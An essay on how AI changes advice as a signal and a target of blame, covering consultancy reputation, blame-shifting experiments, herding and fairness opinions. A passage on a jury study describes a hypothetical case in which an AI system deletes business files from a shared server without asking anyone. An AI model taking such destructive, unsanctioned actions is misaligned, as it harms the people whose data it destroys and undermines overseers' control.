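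Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that employers on the same site relied more on workers' reputation scores instead after the site launched its writing tool in April 2023. They studied 5.8 million bids from the months before and after the launch. The correlation between a tailored proposal and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent, and it fell further among employers who had recently hired for similar work. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past work and reviews, rose by 22 percent. They found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed, though they call this result preliminary.

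Reputation may be a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could observe about workers, including their reputation on the site, accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. A shift towards reputation also favours established workers over newcomers, whatever their ability.

The closest corporate equivalents to these proposals are documents people write on their own behalf, such as a consultancy's pitch for a contract, a business plan sent to a bank, or a board's own case for closing a factory. AI should weaken these documents as signals in the same way, to the extent that readers treated the effort of writing them as evidence. The effect will probably be smaller where readers have other ways to check. A bank can spend a week questioning managers before it lends $50 million, but no employer would spend a week questioning applicants for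 a $100 coding job.

The freelancers' experience is a weaker guide to reports signed by an outside firm, because the freelancers were vouching only for themselves. But when employers could no longer trust the writing, they paid more attention to the writer's history. If lenders also stop trusting the writing in reports and pay more attention to the adviser's history, AI could make an established adviser's name more valuable.

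### What an adviser stands to lose

Suppose the manufacturer's board offers a consultancy $1 million to endorse the factory closure, which the consultancy believes would be a mistake. A firm willing to sign anything can skip the work, so the whole fee is profit. It will refuse if the chance of detection, multiplied by the future income it would lose if detected, is greater than the fee. With a 20 percent chance of detection, it would have to stand to lose more than $5 million.

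For strategy advice, a 20 percent chance of detection may be too high an estimate. Stahl (2018) notes in *Impact of management consulting* that the results of consulting projects are often very hard to measure, even when the consultants' fee depends on them. Once the factory has closed, nobody can observe what it would have earned. If the chance of detection is only 2 percent, the income at stake must exceed $50 million.

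A large consultancy earns far more than that, but only the income it would lose in a scandal counts toward the bond. If most clients would stay, the bond is small even for a large firm. The partner who brings in the fee may also collect a bonus this year and retire before anyone discovers the problem, leaving his colleagues with the loss.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) applies this kind of calculation to sellers whose quality buyers can't judge in advance and whose promises no court will enforce. (Benjamin Klein is not the Peter Klein who wrote about consultants.) The paper's assumptions favour honesty, since every buyer hears about cheating at once and never again trusts the cheat to supply high quality. Even so, if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of doing the job properly, the seller will always cheat, because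 the future sales he would lose earn him no profit. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the quality they can check. To keep sellers honest, the price has to stay far enough above cost that the lost profits outweigh the gain from cheating.

If AI makes the market for advice more competitive, it can therefore make advisers less trustworthy. Suppose a consultancy's good name brings in 600,000 dollars of profit a year. If that profit continues indefinitely, it is worth 6,000,000 dollars today at a discount rate of 10 percent. A 20 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of 1,200,000 dollars, so the firm turns down the board's offer. If rivals using AI reduce the profit to 400,000 dollars a year, its present value falls to 4,000,000 dollars and the expected loss to 800,000, so the firm accepts. Lenders then have less reason to believe what the firm signs, even if its analysts are doing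 better work than ever.

The fee for a false endorsement may also fall. If the going rate for a factory report drops to 640,000 dollars, as in the earlier example with several competing firms, a consultancy with 4,000,000 dollars at stake will again refuse to give a false endorsement, since a stake of 3,200,000 is now enough to keep it honest. However, a board that badly wants a false endorsement can offer more than the going rate, perhaps by promising other work.

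Klein and Leffler's argument also suggests that, despite the pressure on fees, endorsements could remain expensive long after the analysis behind them has become cheap. Buyers who understand the problem will distrust a cut-price seller, so undercutting wins little business. Rivals instead compete by spending on advertising and other things that lose their value if the firm loses its good name. If lenders trust only one firm, and it keeps the 360,000 dollars it saves on each report, its profits and its bond both grow.

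Cheap analysis may also make a false endorsement more likely to be caught. If lenders or the union can repeat the consultancy's calculations for a few hundred dollars, the chance of catching one might rise from 20 to 40 percent. A consultancy with 4,000,000 dollars at stake would then expect to lose 1,600,000 and would refuse the original offer. But the lenders or the union would need to see the company's documents, which the board may not want to share.

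### How investors and boards react

Donald Bergh and Patrick Gibbons (2011) used share prices to test whether hiring consultants sends a signal. According to the study's abstract, they studied 118 listed companies that had publicly announced hiring a consultancy. In *Does the stock market appreciate management consultants?*, Vermeulen (2010) puts the number at 116 and reports that the announcement raised share prices by an average of 1.4 percent. For a company worth 1 billion dollars, that would be 14 million dollars, far more than most consulting projects cost.

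Companies that were already performing well accounted for the whole gain. The reaction was negative for the weakest performers. Vermeulen attributes this to investors concluding that these companies were in deeper trouble than investors had thought. It made no difference whether a company hired McKinsey or a little-known local firm.

That last result fits poorly with the idea that a reputational bond makes the signal credible. McKinsey has more to lose than a small local consultancy, so its name should move share prices more. Perhaps it doesn't because the consultancy has not endorsed anything on the day of the announcement. It stakes its reputation on the report, which may arrive months later and never become public. Investors may be reacting to something simpler, such as the managers' willingness to let outsiders examine the business.

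The price may have risen because investors expected the consultants to improve the company, as the Belgian productivity figures suggest they sometimes do, rather than because hiring them signalled quality. Companies that announced a contract but cancelled it before work began, for reasons outside their control, would help to separate the two explanations. These companies should still do better than investors expected before the announcement if hiring consultants reveals quality that a company already has, but not if the consultants' work creates the gain.

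Bergh and Gibbons could study only companies that chose to make an announcement. Peter Klein adds that we would need to know about companies that could have hired a consultancy but didn't. *An Examination of the Effect of Management Consultant Engagements on Public Sentiment* (Archibald, 2024) has the same problem. It used data from 2000 to 2022 to compare 190 listed American companies that had disclosed their use of consultants with a large control group. The companies that disclosed had better public sentiment, less volatile finances and more upgrades from stock analysts. But managers probably disclose a consulting contract when they expect it to make a good impression.

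Most companies don't disclose that they have hired consultants, so lenders and investors can't learn anything from the hiring. If companies hired consultants mainly to signal to outsiders, it would make no sense to keep this secret.

A secret contract can still send a signal inside the company. One reader of Peter Klein's post had seen boards more or less impose consultants on executives to get an independent view of their strategy, and added that executives can use consultants to gain credibility with the board. An executive signals honesty only by volunteering, because one with false figures would risk exposure by doing so. When the board imposes the consultants, it learns from their findings but not from the executive's consent.

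This kind of signal should still work when analysis is cheap, because an executive who opens her files risks exposure no matter who reads them. If an AI system can read every contract and invoice in her division overnight, an executive with something to hide has more reason to refuse access than when a few consultants were sampling them. The board could then learn more than it used to from whether she agrees, at a fraction of the price. Private companies that volunteer for an audit also risk exposure.

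### Could an AI system have a reputation to lose?

Paying for an AI report sends no signal, since anyone can afford one. The financial research tasks in Vals AI's test cost about 5 dollars each. For the report to be credible, the AI system or the company behind it would need a reputation to lose if the report proved wrong.

An AI developer that earns 5 dollars from a report has almost no reason to falsify it. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the risk of losing 25 dollars of future income would be enough to deter it. But it also has little reason to make sure the report is right. Checking the factory's figures might cost 50,000 dollars, while skipping the check may lose the developer one subscriber. The developer's income may be enormous, but very little of it depends on this kind of judgement, because customers who use the same model to write software won't leave if it misjudges a factory.

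A smaller company could make its income depend on such judgements. It would run an AI reviewer, sign the conclusions in its own name, and go out of business if lenders stopped believing them. To win lenders' trust, it would first need a record of judgements that somebody had later checked. If 59 comparable endorsements in a row had proved sound, lenders could be 95 percent confident that the reviewer's error rate was below 5 percent. To be equally confident that it was below 1 percent, they would need 299. It can take years to find out whether closing a factory was wise, and by then the company may have replaced the underlying model several times, so most of its record would come from models it no longer uses.

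Outsiders could test an AI reviewer's skill faster by giving it the files from several hundred old decisions whose results are now known, and grading its answers within days. They would have to choose cases that weren't in the model's training data. However, good results wouldn't show that the reviewer's owner would turn down money for a particular answer, because nobody would have offered any during the test.

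It also matters who grades the adviser's work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a system that would record each task an AI agent completes, including how long it took, what it cost and how good the result was in the opinion of whoever assigned it. A bad record would reduce the agent's future earnings, so the record would work as a reputational bond. But a client should not grade an endorsement it paid for, because a board that wanted to close its factory will give top marks to a reviewer that agreed. Stahl describes a business that monitors consulting projects and rates the consultants' work. The client can use that rating to decide whether the consultants have earned a success fee. An AI reviewer would need a similar independent grader, preferably one chosen by the lenders and employees who have to rely on the endorsement.

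Existing reputation systems for AI agents fall well short of this. Since January 2026, AI agents have been able to rate one another in public registries on the Ethereum blockchain. *AgentValve* (2026) reports measurements of these registries by Xiong and colleagues, who found that ratings rarely came with evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. A single top rating, which cost about 5 cents to post on Ethereum, was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90 out of 100, the score the researchers used as a typical threshold for trust. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposal for rating AI agents that write and review software, lists several unsolved problems, including how newcomers get started and how to verify work while protecting privacy. The privacy problem would be severe for advisers, because the evidence for their conclusions is in their clients' confidential files.

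Klein and Leffler assumed that a cheat could not return to the same trade under a new name. The owner of an AI agent may be able to do so by registering the same model again with a clean record. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines markets where agents have no lasting identity and where collateral, a deposit that the owner can lose, replaces reputation. In the factory example, the deposit would have to exceed 5,000,000 dollars. If tying up that money costs 4 percent a year, and the deposit has to stay in place for five years while the facts emerge, the cost comes to 1,000,000 dollars, which is the entire fee. *Tempting the Agent* raises the possibility that excessive collateral could defeat its purpose by making honest work unprofitable.

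The owner could spread the cost by using one deposit to back many endorsements, but it would then be tempted to sell many false ones at once. If it sold ten, it would collect 10,000,000 dollars. Assuming each has an independent 20 percent chance of detection, the chance that at least one would be detected is about 89 percent. The owner would therefore expect to lose about 4,500,000 dollars of its deposit, which is much less than it would collect.

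## Who takes the blame, and can a machine take it?

An adviser can also help a client by taking blame that would otherwise fall on the decision-maker, and losing some of its own reputation as a result. It can do this whether or not it is legally liable for any harm.

Suppose the manufacturer's chief executive wants to close the factory, which employs 300 people. She could decide alone, follow a consultancy's report, or follow one her staff produced with an AI system. The savings and job losses are the same in each case. Employees may blame her for the closure even if it was right for the company. Directors and investors are more likely to blame her if it proves to be a mistake. An adviser could protect her from both groups in different ways.

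### Letting someone else make the unfair choice

Economists study the employees' kind of blame with games in which one player divides real money and others have to accept the result. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which a player repeatedly either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got much less when agents decided, often close to nothing. The paper's explanation is that the player who hires the agent feels less responsible, while the agent feels he is only carrying out orders. In the same way, a chief executive and a consultancy could together close a factory that neither would have closed alone. But the experiments measured how people divided the money, not whom the recipients blamed.

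Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, measured blame by how much money a bystander took from a player. Sixty-four people played in groups of four. The first player could divide $10 with a recipient who had nothing, or sell the right to divide it to an intermediary who had $5 of her own. The bystander could then reduce the first player's earnings. On average, bystanders took $5.22 from first players who kept the whole $10 and $4.30 from those who sold the right for $10. The recipient did no better after the sale, because an intermediary who had paid $10 had to keep the whole $10 she was dividing.

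The intermediary in that case had nothing to decide, so merely standing between the first player and the recipient was worth 92 cents. Coffman concludes that people judge an act by its direct consequences. But in a version of the game framed as taking money from the recipient instead of withholding it, using a third party made no reliable difference. Employees who lose their jobs probably feel that the company has taken something from them, so a passive go-between might do little to shield the chief executive from blame.

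An intermediary who makes a real choice gives much more protection. In the main experiment in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four for points worth about $2.40 each. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and the second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also let the second player choose. One of the other two could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group. In a separate version with 132 students, the first player could leave the choice to a die, which had a 40 percent chance of producing the unequal split.

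| How the unequal split came about | Average points taken from first player | Average points taken from second player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player let second player choose | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player chose it (version with a die) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| First player let the die decide | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Leaving the choice to another person cut the first player's punishment by 69 percent, and most of the punishment moved to the person who chose. Leaving it to a die cut the punishment by 36 percent, and hardly any of it moved to the second player, who had done nothing.

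First players seem to have expected this. When punishment was possible, 56 percent of them left the choice to the second player, compared with 17 percent when it was not. Those who delegated also earned more, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the equal split and 4.73 for those who chose the unequal one. When other students played the game ten times, the share who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five, and the punishers never became harsher towards those who delegated.

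Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed dividing responsibility for a bad outcome in proportion to how much each person's actions raised its perceived likelihood. Suppose the factory's employees initially thought closure was 40 percent likely. Their estimate rose to 60 percent when the chief executive hired a consultancy known for cutting costs, to 90 percent when the consultancy recommended closure, and to 100 percent when she announced it. The recommendation accounts for 30 points of the 60-point increase and her two decisions account for the other 30, so she and the consultancy are each half responsible. If she had acted alone, she would be fully responsible.

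Under this rule only people can be responsible, so a player who leaves a choice to a die bears all the responsibility for a bad result. If employees think of an AI report as they would a die, it gives the chief executive no protection. Real punishers did partly spare players who used the die, but they were harsher than the rule on a first player who delegated the choice to another person. He received a quarter of the punishment, although the rule would have given him only about 2 percent of the responsibility if punishers had known how often players made each choice. Even so, Bartling and Fischbacher found that the rule predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions.

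### Careers, and consultants who are "hired to be fired"

The effect could be smaller or larger in the factory closure than in these games. The second player in Zurich made the decision, whereas a consultancy only recommends and the chief executive still has to sign. She also picks the consultancy and writes its instructions, so employees can blame her for choosing a firm that always recommends cuts. On the other hand, the experimenters removed every respectable reason for delegating, such as the other person's expertise. A chief executive can claim that she hired experts because she needed them, so she may be more convincing than a student who obviously wanted to avoid punishment.

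The most important limitation of these experiments is that the participants had no career at stake. The students were anonymous, and most of them played once for a few dollars. A chief executive negotiates with the same union the next year, and her board remembers the closure when it decides whether to renew her contract. An hour-long experiment cannot show whether blame that shifts to a consultancy stays there months later, or whether the board eventually decides that she should have known better.

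Bringing in another person can also lead people to blame both that person and the decision-maker. In *Shifting Blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. The recipients could punish either of them, and they punished both. West Virginia University's critics likewise objected to its consultants and still blamed its administrators.

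A bolder claim is that companies hire consultants partly to be able to fire them. If a risky or unpopular recommendation goes badly, the client can end the contract and blame the consultants. Politicians have long used subordinates in this way. Bartling and Fischbacher cite Pendleton Herring, who argued in 1940 that an American president should hand particular objectives to people he can disgrace and remove if they fail. A consultancy is even easier to remove because its contract is temporary.

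The arrangement makes economic sense if the same blame costs the consultancy less than it would cost the client. Suppose public anger over the closure would cost the chief executive a job worth 3,000,000 dollars to her, but would cost the consultancy only 100,000 dollars in lost business, because its other clients have no factory in that town. Any fee between those figures leaves both better off. But she would pay it with the company's money, so the company might buy protection that benefits only her.

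But a consultancy that loses little by being blamed is a poor source of the credible endorsement described earlier, which depends on the adviser having a lot to lose. A client may therefore have to choose between a firm whose endorsement persuades people and a firm that can easily take the blame. The same firm could do both for different audiences, if the lenders who rely on its name don't care about attacks in a local newspaper.

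There is little direct evidence from real companies. Bartling and Fischbacher quote an advertisement in which the McShane Group, which supplied temporary executives to troubled companies, promised that the permanent leadership could take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings" towards the person who had made the unpopular decisions. This shows that a firm thought clients would pay for someone to take the blame, but not that the arrangement works. The best studies of consulting use tax records and hospital accounts, which do not record whom anybody blamed. Researchers would have to compare how long chief executives kept their jobs after closures that went badly, with and without consultants. They would also need to allow for the possibility that chief executives who already feel insecure are more likely to hire consultants.

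Secrecy is as much a problem for the scapegoat theory as for signalling, since the public can't blame a consultancy it doesn't know was hired. If companies often hire consultancies to absorb blame, this must work mainly inside the company, where employees and directors know who wrote the report.

### Being wrong along with everyone else

Directors and investors may care less about fairness than about whether the chief executive is good at her job. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explain why managers who worry about how others judge their ability may copy one another and ignore what they know. In their model, some managers are able and others are not, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. Able managers receive useful information about an investment, while the others receive noise. Able managers also tend to receive the same information, so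 they usually make the same mistakes.

To see how this protects people, suppose half of all chief executives are able. An able one reads the evidence about her factory correctly 80 percent of the time, and able ones facing the same question always read it the same way. The others choose at random. Two chief executives at similar companies must decide whether to close a factory, and investors later learn which decision was right. If each acts on her own reading, Bayes' rule gives these results.

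| What investors see | Chance that the second chief executive is able |
| --- | --- |
| Both were right | 65 percent |
| Only the second was right | 53 percent |
| Both were wrong | 46 percent |
| Only the second was wrong | 13 percent |

The third row is calculated from how often both people are wrong, which is 20 percent of the time if both are able, 10 percent if only one is, and 25 percent if neither is. Either person could be the only able one, so the 10 percent case counts twice, and the chance that the second is able is (0.2 + 0.1) / (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.25), or about 46 percent. If she had been wrong with nobody to compare her to, it would have been 29 percent. The chance is higher here because investors who see two people make the same mistake suspect that the evidence was misleading.

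Suppose the first chief executive has closed his factory, but the second reads the evidence as favouring keeping hers open. The two readings cancel out, so she thinks each decision is equally likely to be right. If she follows her own reading, investors' confidence in her ability will end up at either 53 or 13 percent, depending on whether she proves right, an average of 33. If she copies him, it will end up at 65 or 46 percent, an average of about 56. She therefore protects her reputation by closing the factory, even though her own reading favours keeping it open. Even if investors realise that she would have copied him anyway, they learn nothing about her and their confidence stays at 50 percent, which is still better for her than 33.

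Scharfstein and Stein modelled managers, but their argument extends to a consultancy that many companies use. If several manufacturers close factories on its standard advice and later regret it, each chief executive can point to the others, so the advice protects her even though it was wrong. Nobody has to blame the consultancy either, because the shared mistake reduces the total blame instead of moving it to someone else. An obscure consultancy with an original recommendation can't offer this protection, however good its analysis.

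Scharfstein and Stein had held that managers would copy each other for the sake of their reputations only if able managers tended to make the same mistakes. In *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that, except in degenerate cases, managers in the model copy each other even without this assumption. A manager who wants to look like a good forecaster has reason to follow a colleague simply because the colleague may be right. So even solid evidence that companies follow the same consultants' advice would not prove that they do it to share blame.

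Managers can also hide in a crowd in other ways. Devenow and Welch (1996) distinguish managers who "hide in the herd" to avoid evaluation from those who "ride the herd" to prove their quality. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev argue that a manager with a failing project may delay ending it until an industry-wide shock ends good projects too. The chief executive could keep a hopeless factory open until the next recession, then close it when other companies are closing theirs. She wouldn't need an adviser to do this, but the company would lose money while she waited.

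AI could supply this kind of protection cheaply. If dozens of manufacturers ask the same few models whether to close a factory, they will probably get similar answers and make the same mistakes. A chief executive who followed the usual AI recommendation could then argue that any sensible manager would have done the same. But this argument would work only if her directors knew what the models had recommended to other companies, and those conversations are private. The directors might also question her high pay if she is just following a model's recommendations.

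### Early evidence on blaming machines

An AI report could also increase the blame on whoever uses it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an automated system fails and people blame the nearest human, who had little control over it. That person protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. At the manufacturer, that person might be the analyst who typed in the question, or the chief executive.

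*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports the opposite result from a laboratory experiment. Participants had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles, then chose whether to rely on their own answers or delegate the task. Some could delegate to another person, and others to an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The result affected the pay of a different participant, who could then reward or punish the one who had made the choice. When the result was good, it made no difference whether a person or an algorithm had produced it. When it was bad, participants who had relied on the algorithm were treated more leniently than those who had relied on a person.

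This seems to conflict with the Zurich experiment, where a die gave less protection than a person did. The most likely reason is that the games involved different kinds of wrongdoing. A first player who used the die stood to gain from the unequal split and could have guaranteed the fair one, whereas someone who relied on the algorithm gained nothing from its mistakes and may have been trying to help. If that is right, an AI report would protect the chief executive from blame better if she closed a factory because of a wrong forecast than if she closed a profitable one to increase her bonus.

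Participants in the puzzle experiment did not seem to anticipate the advantage, since they were about as willing to delegate to a person as to an algorithm. Punishment applied only to the participant who had made the decision, so the experiment measured how much blame he escaped, not whether anyone blamed the algorithm.

People may also behave worse when a machine does the work. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to a machine agent. More than 80 percent cheated when they could give the machine a goal, and fewer did when they had to give it explicit rules. The language models in the experiments, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but the finding concerns the people giving the instructions. Hamman and colleagues found something similar with human agents.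 A chief executive might ask an AI system to find the cheapest way to run the company and feel less responsible for a closure it proposes than for one she proposed herself.

Other early studies differ on how much people blame machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews one which found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made mistakes in the same car. Another found that people blamed automated drivers more.

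### Who picks up the AI system's share

In their own experiment, from November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues examined what people do with this blame when they can no longer assign it to the machine. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors and gave each two of four cases in which generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm.

In the first case, a criminal cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos, and her husband fell for a fake kidnapping. In the second, a man with kidney problems followed a weight-loss plan that a friend had got from an AI system, and ignored its advice to see a doctor. In the third, an editor gave an author's confidential manuscript to an AI system, which later leaked it. In the fourth, an AI system deleted business files from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

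The jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself. Of the 190 jurors who passed the reading checks on both cases, 69, or 36 percent, gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. The system received some fault in 25 percent of individual judgements. The share was 40 percent for the manuscript and 37 percent for the deleted files, but only 16 percent for the kidnapping and 10 percent for the weight-loss plan.

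The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In the manuscript case, three jurors who had first divided the fault the same way reassigned the system's 15 percent differently.

| Percentage of fault | Author (victim) | AI company | Editor (user) | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
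| One juror's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | not allowed |
| Another juror's second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | not allowed |
| The remaining juror's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | not allowed |

In the first of these second answers, the juror moves all of the system's fault to the AI company, much as an employer answers for an employee. In the next, the juror raises everyone's share by about the same proportion. In the last, the juror assigns so much fault to the author and the editor that the company ends up with less than it started with.

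Of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI system, 71 (73 percent) moved at least some of its fault to someone other than the company, which Nguyen and colleagues call "blame leakage". That share went to the user alone in 31 judgements, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. Under a stricter test, which counts only increases beyond what a proportional division would produce, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgements (27 percent).

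The 73 percent is easy to over-interpret because it includes jurors who only scaled up their other numbers. In the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, the researchers had also written the story so that the company did nothing to cause the harm, which gave jurors a good reason to blame someone else. Even the 27 percent may be too high, because people often change their numbers a little when they repeat a task, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without learning that the AI system could not be at fault.

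In the last round, the researchers told some jurors about legal rules under which a small change in fault can decide whether a victim gets full compensation or none. This rarely changed their answers. Among these jurors, 3.9 percent of judgements moved across the rule's threshold, compared with 2.3 percent among those who were not told. Who pays for an AI system's mistakes is a separate legal question.

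The chief executive who follows an AI report is in the position of the user. When jurors were told to leave the AI system out, about half of the judgements that had blamed it moved some of that blame to the user, which is bad news for her if the closure ends up in court. Newspapers and unions don't have to follow the court's rule and can keep blaming the AI system. Their reactions may look more like the jurors' first answers, in which three-quarters of the judgements gave the system no fault. If she had hired a consultancy instead, the jurors could have blamed it in both rounds.

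The cases also differ from a factory closure because they involved accidents, and the victims had often been careless. Closing a factory is deliberate, and its employees have usually done nothing wrong. Jurors would therefore have less reason to shift blame to the employees, leaving more for the chief executive and the AI company.

### What a target of blame needs

The experiments suggest that an adviser absorbs blame best when people think it had a choice, see it as separate from the decision-maker, and believe it can suffer a loss. The effect of choice is clearest in the Zurich experiment, where a second player lost 3.96 points after choosing the unequal split but only 0.68 after standing by while a die determined it. The appearance of choice may be enough, though, since Feier and colleagues mention experiments in which people blamed an intermediary who was effectively powerless.

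An AI system's separation from its owner matters because blame directed at someone's instrument tends to come back to its owner. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors reasoned this way. One held the AI system partly at fault for deleting the files, but added that it could do so only because the company's settings allowed it. Another juror put 65 percent of the fault on the system because it had deleted the files without asking anybody. People who think of AI as this second juror did may treat it as an independent adviser.

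It matters that whoever takes the blame loses something, because angry people want someone to suffer for the harm. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish somebody for a harm but a machine caused it. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed their passengers, which Feier and colleagues see as a possible example. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found that people think machines can do wrong and will punish them for it, but feel less satisfied that justice has been done than when they punish a human. People who are still angry after punishing a machine may then look for a person to punish.

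| | Seen as having had a choice | Separate from the chief executive | Able to suffer a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house AI tool | By some people | No | No |
| Vendor's AI system | By some people | Partly | The vendor can, but will lose little |
| Consulting firm | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

An in-house AI tool is the weakest candidate for taking the blame. The chief executive's own staff set it up, chose its documents and asked the question, so employees will probably see its report as hers. She could publicly scrap the tool, as she might dismiss a consultancy, but nobody would suffer and she could have a replacement running the same afternoon. The tool might still soften criticism of an honest forecasting error, as the algorithm did in the puzzle experiment.

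A system from an outside vendor is somewhat better at taking blame. The vendor has a name, a head office and customers to lose, and some jurors moved all the AI system's fault onto the company that provided it. But the vendor never saw this factory's accounts or decided that it should close. It can reply that the same system would have produced a case for keeping the factory open if the chief executive had asked for one. It would also lose little, since few customers will leave over a closure in a town they have never visited. A vendor might attract far more blame if its system recommended hundreds of closures and people began to see them as one scandal.

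A consulting firm meets the conditions best, though not perfectly. Its partners could have recommended keeping the factory open or turned down the work, and they can lose clients, bonuses and their reputation. The fee is the main weakness, because employees may suspect that the chief executive paid for the answer she wanted. If they are sure of it, the consultants no longer seem to have had a real choice, and employees go back to blaming her.

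None of this requires the consultants to do the analysis themselves. An AI system could write the report while a few partners visit the factory, take responsibility for the recommendation and face the union when it becomes public. The partners would still need to look as if they had made up their own minds. If it came out that they had signed the report without reading it, the union could more persuasively accuse them of negligence, and the chief executive would have to explain why she hired them.

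An AI vendor could try to sell the same service by publishing recommendations in its own name and refusing clients whose plans it thought were bad. It would then have a choice of clients, some independence and a reputation at stake in each case. But it would also need people to decide which clients to refuse and to answer for those decisions in public, which would make it a small consulting firm.

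## Legal cover: fairness opinions, credit ratings and proxy advice

A director who escapes public anger over a decision can still end up in court, where having taken advice helps. Judges and regulators can create a market for outside opinions without requiring anyone to buy them, by treating people who relied on an adviser more leniently than people who relied on their own judgement.

### The lawsuit behind fairness opinions

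In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, agreed to sell it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, almost 50 percent above the market price. At a two-hour meeting, he described the deal to his directors for about 20 minutes and they approved it. They had not read the merger agreement, and nobody had worked out what the company was worth. Shareholders sued, and in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court ruled three to two that the directors had been grossly negligent. The defendants later settled for $23.5 million.

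The judges objected to how the directors had made their decision, but did not find that 55 dollars was too low. They also wrote that the law did not require a fairness opinion or any other outside valuation. Boards and their lawyers still concluded that a banker's letter would have given the Trans Union directors something to cite in their defense, for a tiny fraction of the company's price.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate law makes such a letter valuable. Directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on a report from the company's officers or employees. The same protection covers a report from anyone else the company chose with reasonable care, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise. The Trans Union directors claimed this protection because they had relied on Van Gorkom's talk. The court refused it because he barely knew the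 terms of the agreement and the directors had not questioned him.

Delaware reduced the danger in 1986 by letting companies adopt charters that free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. It extended the option to senior officers in 2022. According to the law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights*, 53 companies asked shareholders to approve such a provision for officers in the first half of 2026, and 87 percent of the proposals passed.

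Boards kept buying fairness opinions after 1986, which suggests that fear of paying damages for carelessness was not their only reason. A judge can still hold up a merger, and shareholders can still accuse directors of favouring one buyer for selfish reasons. Directors also have a stronger defence if shareholders approved the deal with full information, which includes a summary of the bank's analysis.

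### What a bank puts in the letter

In a fairness opinion, a bank states only that the price is fair "from a financial point of view" as of a certain date. The bank doesn't say whether another buyer would pay more or how shareholders should vote. It usually takes management's forecasts as given and disclaims any duty to check them.

The bank supports the letter with a presentation that values the company by several methods. One method adds up the cash the company should generate in future, discounted because it arrives later. Suppose a company will generate 100 million dollars next year, growing by 3 percent a year forever. Its value is 100 million divided by the difference between the discount rate and 3 percent. That is about 1.67 billion dollars at a discount rate of 9 percent, 1.43 billion at 10 percent and 1.25 billion at 11 percent. A bank that finds all three rates reasonable can tell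 the sellers that 1.3 billion is fair. An AI system can repeat the calculation for thousands of rates and forecasts in minutes, but somebody has to decide which rates and forecasts are reasonable.

The bank may not be neutral about whether the price is fair. Often it also advises on the deal and earns most of its money only if the deal goes through. Suppose it gets 2 million dollars for delivering the opinion, whatever its conclusion, and another 18 million when the merger closes (the figures are invented). If it called the price unfair, it would probably lose the 18 million. US brokerage rules require banks to disclose such arrangements to shareholders, and some boards pay a second bank a flat fee for another opinion.

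Cheaper analysis barely changes these fees. If the valuation work costs the bank $200,000 and AI cuts that by 90 percent, the bank saves $180,000, which is 9 percent of the fee for the opinion and less than 1 percent of everything the bank hopes to earn.

### Could directors rely on an AI valuation?

Section 141(e) protects a board's reliance on a "person", and an AI system is not legally a person. The company that developed it is, but that company has not given the board an opinion on the merger and has probably disclaimed responsibility in its terms of use. A board that consulted an AI system directly about a merger would therefore have trouble claiming the protection.

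The chief financial officer could run the valuation with AI, check it and present it as her own report. Directors may rely on an officer's report, so the statute would probably protect them, provided they questioned her properly. But she may keep her job or collect a bonus if the merger succeeds, and boards hire outsiders largely to avoid the suspicion that such interests influenced the valuation. An outside bank could also do the valuation with AI and sign the letter as before. The directors would still be protected, and most of the bank's analysts would have less to do.

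Directors can also defend themselves without the statute by showing that they informed themselves before deciding, and under *Van Gorkom* they can choose how to do so. A board that spent two days testing an AI valuation might persuade a judge more easily than one that accepted a letter from a bank that stood to gain 18 million dollars from the deal.

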